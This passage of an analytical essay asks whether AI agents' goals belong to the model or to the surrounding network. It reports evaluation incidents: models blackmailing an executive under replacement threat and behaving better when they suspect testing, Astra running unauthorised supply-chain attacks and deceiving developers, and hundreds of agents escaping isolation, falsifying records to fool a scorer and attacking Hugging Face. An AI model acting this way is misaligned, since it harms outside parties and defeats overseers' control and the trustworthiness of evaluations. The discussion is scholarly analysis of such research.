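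Testers would also have to deal with models that suspect a test. Anthropic sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model wrote about its situation. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. This counts against the simplest version of the story explanation, since a model that blackmailed because it recognised a fiction should have done so more often when it wrote that the scenario was artificial. But nobody assigned the model's beliefs at random, so the comparison is not an experiment, and its written beliefs may be as unreliable as its account of addition.

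The difference also makes the zero scores harder to interpret. Later models might be safer, or they might recognise a scenario that has become famous and resembles their training stories. Arghal and colleagues make the general point that a system with bad goals could behave well whenever that served those goals. The blackmail results can be explained without such cunning. A model could simply have learned to behave well in situations that look like tests, and might behave worse elsewhere.

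### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. Summerfield and colleagues say the ape researchers attributed human traits to the apes too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they warn researchers who study scheming against the same mistakes.

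The best-known case from that period is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his team taught to sign. Terrace at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. When he studied video recordings, he found that Nim often repeated what a teacher had just signed, and that teachers had unintentionally prompted many of his signs. The blackmail scenario has a similar weakness, because the researchers arranged the facts that suggested blackmail.

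The charge of relying on anecdotes applies to the case of the Anthropic model that invented identities to win over a software maintainer, but not to the blackmail tests, which Anthropic repeated many times for each model and compared with control runs. The criticism about theory applies more strongly to these tests. They were not designed to distinguish a model pursuing its own survival from one completing a familiar plot, so even a blackmail rate of 96 per cent does not show which is happening.

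In 2025 Anthropic said it knew of no cases of this kind of misalignment in real use. The Medicare breach happened on a real system, but it is a poor example of self-interest because the agent was pursuing its assigned task. The blackmail runs in which models faced replacement but no goal conflict come closest to evidence that models have goals of their own, but those runs took place in a single short scenario.

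### Which sceptical claims have survived

At least some language models now look beyond the next word. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a model chooses "an" because it anticipates "accountant". Models can also do more than reproduce what people have already written, since they have proved mathematical results that mathematicians had left open, for which there was no existing proof to copy.

Maar and colleagues quote another sceptical argument, from Subbarao Kambhampati and others, that a system that takes the same time over every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. A fixed time per token does limit how hard a problem a model can solve in one step, but it does not rule out planning, since the Sokoban network plans with a fixed amount of calculation for each move. An AI agent can also spread its work over thousands of tokens and check intermediate results with its tools, so the limit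 on a single token does not apply to the agent as a whole.

In 2023 Joey Hong and colleagues, whom Everitt and colleagues cite, found that language models did not aim to accomplish anything in a conversation. The trading agents of 2026 did hold a goal under pressure, but the researchers had given it to them. Sceptics can still say that nobody has shown a present model carrying a goal of its own from one task to another against its instructions, and that agents are still influenced by things irrelevant to their goal, such as a useless key or another agent's bad habits.

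The lack of evidence for such goals does not prove that they are absent. Most of the work on hidden planning used open models that are much weaker than the agents companies now sell, and tools for tracing such planning in larger models are still scarce. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. They also suggest that ordinary training on text puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the model continues from the original text whatever it predicted. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train agents, makes a model continue from its own earlier choices, and this may teach it to plan further ahead.

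## Whether the goals belong to the model or to the network around it

Research on planning and goal drift mostly tested what a model does with a goal. But agents that took over another agent's record often drifted because that agent had drifted, so the model alone did not determine what they pursued. Theorists of distributed agency would expect this, since on their view an AI agent's goals belong to a network that includes the model, its harness, its instructions, and the people and machines it deals with.

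Researchers can test this by changing one part of the network at a time. If a goal belongs to the model, the model should keep it in new surroundings, as the heating planner does when it preheats a friend's house. If the goal belongs to the surroundings, another model placed there should adopt it. Two sets of results from September 2026 come close to these tests, although in each case the researchers changed more than it seems.

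### One model on two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how OpenAI's newest model at the time did on a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. Nobody tells the agent the rules or what counts as winning, so it has to explore, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many moves the agent needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran Astra on two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward notes it selects but not the private reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves that reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter.

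Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it moves, but that does not explain the gap, which is wide at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The second harness gave Astra back what Astra had already worked out, and added no information about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Without its past reasoning, Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes on them but not the plans that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again at every move.

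This matters for goals because a goal-directed system has to keep tending towards the same outcome. Suppose the harness of the tenant's AI agent wiped its reasoning every night. Each morning the agent would read "keep the house comfortable and cut the bill" and start again without the previous day's plan, and it might well write to the landlord every day. When an agent has to infer its goal, as in these games, it may lose even the goal between moves without help from the harness.

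The harness cannot do this for just any model. Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls the comparison that the benchmark supports. But TNW also reports that another model, Claude Opus 5, went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Either a good harness or a good model can therefore make up for weakness in the other.

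The 99.9 per cent therefore cannot be divided into shares for the model and the harness. Raising Astra's reasoning from none to the maximum added 27.5 points to its score on the Standard harness but 1.9 on the Provider Adapter, partly because there was little room left above 96.7. How much each part adds depends on the other, just as the floor area gained by widening a room depends on its length.

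The comparison also changes two features at once, the retained reasoning and the condensed record, so it cannot show which matters more. OpenAI trains its models with both features switched on, so the Standard harness arguably removes part of the system instead of changing only the model's surroundings. The games measure how well a system finds and reaches a goal that somebody built into them, but they give it no chance to show what else it might do to get there.

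### Three models in one simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did give three OpenAI models that chance, in a simulated security test that recorded whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people's programs rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

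The rates differ widely in the same setting, so the model seems to matter a great deal. A description of only the simulated network, the instructions and the target would have left out this difference. However, several things could produce such a gap without any difference in the models' goals.

Sol's lower rate of unrequested attacks could partly reflect less skill, since a model that attempts an attack and fails does not count as having completed one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI told the models to take over a well-defended simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. However, AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of attack activities more often, not only in completed attacks, so skill at the final step cannot be the whole explanation, although inventing a convincing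 developer also takes skill.

The models may also have differed in how readily they noticed that the environment was a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. A model that suspected a simulation might have treated an attack as harmless, or as a trap. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. That is reasonable for finding out what the model does, but people who use Astra interact with the model and its classifiers together.

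The setting also changed. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The other two models never received this reply. Astra's tendency to ask had therefore changed its surroundings in a way that may have made the attack more likely. Experimenters can start every model in the same setting, but they can't guarantee that every model will meet the same events.

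In OpenAI's own tests the ranking was reversed, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The company has an interest in that result, but both findings may be correct. If they are, how likely a model is to break the rules depends on the network it is in, and each test measures it in one kind of network.

AISI had already seen unrequested attacks outside a simulation. Mythos 5's attempt to win over a software maintainer came from a single security challenge that AISI ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and Sol took the other two. These counts are weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than they appear, because comparing rates requires knowing how many runs each model had, and several actions came from the same run.

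The challenge's designers had contributed too. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that were in scope and some systems that were not, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI identified this as a possible contributing cause. According to SecurityBrief UK's paraphrase, AISI also said the behaviour arose because the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective. The final goal therefore came from the instructions, but models varied in how ready they were to deceive a stranger to reach it.

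Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) supports this division. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal, and found that every model it tested on its cyber evaluations attempted to cheat at least some of the time. Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests. By that definition, a cheating agent keeps the goal it was given but breaks the limits on how to reach it.

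### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026 both the model and its surroundings mattered, on a much larger scale. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, found a way to write to one another. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, to investigate. The three spent six days at the company and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI wrote a separate report, which they did not see in advance.

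The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them at once. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which means many agents had an impossible task and had not been told. These were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July one of them started a message board, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

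Some agents soon worked out how to produce the required answer without using the specified weakness. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other method, and the agents wrongly concluded from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would check the record of each run. They put most of their joint effort into fooling this check. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. It seemed primarily motivated by a wish to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

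This finding on motive rests partly on the agents' written reasoning, which can misdescribe what a model is doing, as Lindsey and colleagues' arithmetic example showed. But the agents' conduct supports the finding. Many of them were already very confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and a stolen answer key would have been little use to them.

The investigators had other reasons for caution. They could not question the main model involved, an unreleased one that they call HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Collins and Yearley's worry about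 sociologists having to trust experts therefore extends to the experts themselves, who had to trust an account from a model involved in the attack.

HPIM made up about 95 per cent of the attackers and Sol about 5 per cent. The split may only reflect how many agents OpenAI launched with each, so it does not show that HPIM was more prone to attack. The surroundings made a difference, since at most about 6 per cent of the agents launched ever took part in the message board. But of 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

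### The same events in three vocabularies

An ANT researcher could describe the incident using Callon's stages of translation. The scorer was the obligatory passage point, because nobody could pass without satisfying it. An agent called PHASEONE[big] defined the problem for the others, divided the work among them and sent out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little time left and persuaded them to take part in risky experiments. The actants would also include the impossible tasks, the paper about the test and the system in which the agents left their messages.

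This description shows well why the attack happened when and where it did. It gives proper weight to the impossible tasks, which an account of rogue machines would probably skip. It can also include the scorer's imagined check, which affected what hundreds of agents did. But it gives no reason to expect that the agents would have tried something else if Hugging Face had been out of reach. It also relies on traces that the agents could alter, which makes its evidence less reliable than usual. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, in what seem to have been small trials of methods for fooling the scorer.

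Hayles's vocabulary divides the participants further. The agents were cognizers, while the system that held their messages stored and returned text without interpreting it. The concept of a cognitive assemblage directs attention to where an interpretation arose and how it spread. Here, agents misread how the test was marked, passed the misreading to one another and acted on it together for days. The concept also directs attention to which decisions included a person, and no person had approved any of the messages or the attack. These questions point to places where OpenAI could have intervened, such as the moment when supposedly isolated agents first received each other's text. But the vocabulary has no way to distinguish an agent that joined the attack from one that read the board and did not, because both sensed, interpreted and chose.

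An explanation in terms of goals is much shorter. It assumes that the agents tended to bring about a passing score and behaved as if a scorer would inspect their records. From this one could predict that an agent with an impossible task would look for another route, that it would keep going after it had the right answer, and that it would be drawn more to information about the scorer than to solutions. One could make no such predictions about the 2003 blackout, an assemblage without a goal. OpenAI could test the explanation by telling a new group of agents that the scorer looks only at the final answer and seeing whether they still try to disguise their methods.

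However, the account does not explain well why some agents damaged their own chances. The investigators describe "self-risking experiments", in which an agent tried something that would probably ruin its own task so that the others could learn from the result. A system that sought only its own passing score would not do this. Part of the explanation is that some agents risked little, because they thought that seeing the answer by an illegitimate route had already disqualified them. One recruiter told such an agent that it had no score left to lose. But the agents' reasoning also showed a general inclination to help their "peers", and a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

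Critics summarised in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* hold that systems built on language models have no goals independent of their prompts. The self-risking agents look like counterexamples, since they gave up the task their original prompts had set. But messages from other agents also enter the model as text, as prompts do, and the agents received a steady supply of requests once they reached the board. The critics may be right that the goals depended on the input. If so, anyone who can write to an agent, including another agent, can give it goals, and its owner's prompts will not be enough to predict what it does.

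### Harm without a plan

Gian Maria Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* anticipated much of this in 2025. It argues that criminologists have treated AI as a research tool or an instrument for human offenders, and that they should now study how AI agents interact. Campedelli applies ANT's ideas of symmetry, mediation and translation to these interactions. When agents' outputs feed into other agents, he writes, the system may enter a "self-referential regime" and drift away from human behaviour.

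Campedelli's account of agency is fuller than ANT's. He gives agency a computational dimension (the capacity to make decisions and carry out plans), a social one (the capacity to affect relationships) and a legal one (the possible status of a bearer of duties). None of them requires consciousness or intent. Because the computational dimension is a property of the individual system, it adds to ANT the kind of difference that separates Sol from Astra. In practice his framework combines ANT with the approach of the computer scientists who grade agents.

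One of his examples is the German petrol market, where pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without being told to collude. Another is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. He also reports that Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents as failures to coordinate, conflicts, or collusion against people's interests. The message board fits the last category very well.

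The petrol algorithms and the message board are nevertheless different kinds of case. Each pricing algorithm could raise its own profits by responding to its rivals, and high prices followed without any joint plan. The heating planners of a million households would likewise all switch off at 17:00 because they respond to the same tariff. On the message board, agents divided up the work and some gave up their own task to help the rest. Campedelli's ANT vocabulary would describe all these networks as producing effects that no member intended alone, but it provides no way to tell when a network has started to pursue something as a unit.

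He also sets institutions aside, reasoning that one can treat them as collectives of human beings and that his subject is individual machines. This conveniently simplifies his task, but it removes the most useful comparison, because people have long experience deciding when a collective counts as an agent.

### When a network is itself an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed such a test in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that has representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two do not match. The definition requires neither a body nor consciousness, so a simple robot can meet it. A company or a court can too, if it forms its own representations and motivations and acts on them. List later compared group agents with artificial ones, since both are goal-directed without being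 human.

A group cannot always form a coherent view by combining its members' views. Suppose the tenant shares her house with two others, and they agree to write to the landlord if and only if the windows are draughty and he has a duty to fix them.

| | Are the windows draughty? | Must he fix them? | Should we write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First flatmate | Yes | No | No |
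| Second flatmate | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for writing and still refuses to write. Deciding everything by majority would therefore leave the household with opinions it could not sensibly act on. It could instead vote only on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow. It would then write to the landlord although two of its three members think it should not, and nobody could discover its position by asking each member whether to write. List and Pettit take this sort of independence as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right.

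Pricing algorithms in a petrol market fail the test. Each algorithm may be an agent, but nothing in the market represents a joint aim or corrects a member that departs from it. A company such as OpenAI passes because it has procedures for deciding what it will do, and its commitments outlast the employees who made them.

The message board lies between the two. In its favour, the agents kept a shared store of findings and developed rules for working together, including words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to protect shared equipment. They also assigned one another work and changed course together when a more promising route appeared. Agents that arrived on 10 and 11 July joined projects others had started. Some of this is the kind of correction List and Pettit require, since one agent could stop another from harming the common effort.

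Some evidence counts against treating the board as an agent in its own right. The rules did not always work, and cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. Activity on the attack dropped sharply around 12 July, after the runs of all the central coordinators had ended. If the board had been an agent, others would probably have taken over the coordinators' work. But the attack had also failed to produce anything useful about the scorer, so a sensible group would have abandoned it anyway.

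Nearly all the members were also copies of a single model, working on similar tasks with the same false belief. Seven hundred copies with the same goal can look like one agent. To show that the group had a position of its own, researchers would have to find it keeping to a course that most members would have rejected if asked separately. They could set up a smaller board in a closed simulation and remove the coordinator halfway, or give half the members evidence that the scorer checks nothing. If the group weighed the evidence and changed its plan as a whole, List and Pettit's conditions would fit. If each copy followed whatever it had read last, the group would be better described as separate agents sharing a message board.

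If a group were an agent, its members would still have goals of their own. An airline has a schedule to keep and its pilots have their own reasons for flying, although Latour credited purposeful action only to the airline. An agent on the message board could work for its own score in the morning and for the collective in the afternoon. Whether its model would work for the collective again on another board depends on the training that made it inclined to help its peers and on which peers it meets there.
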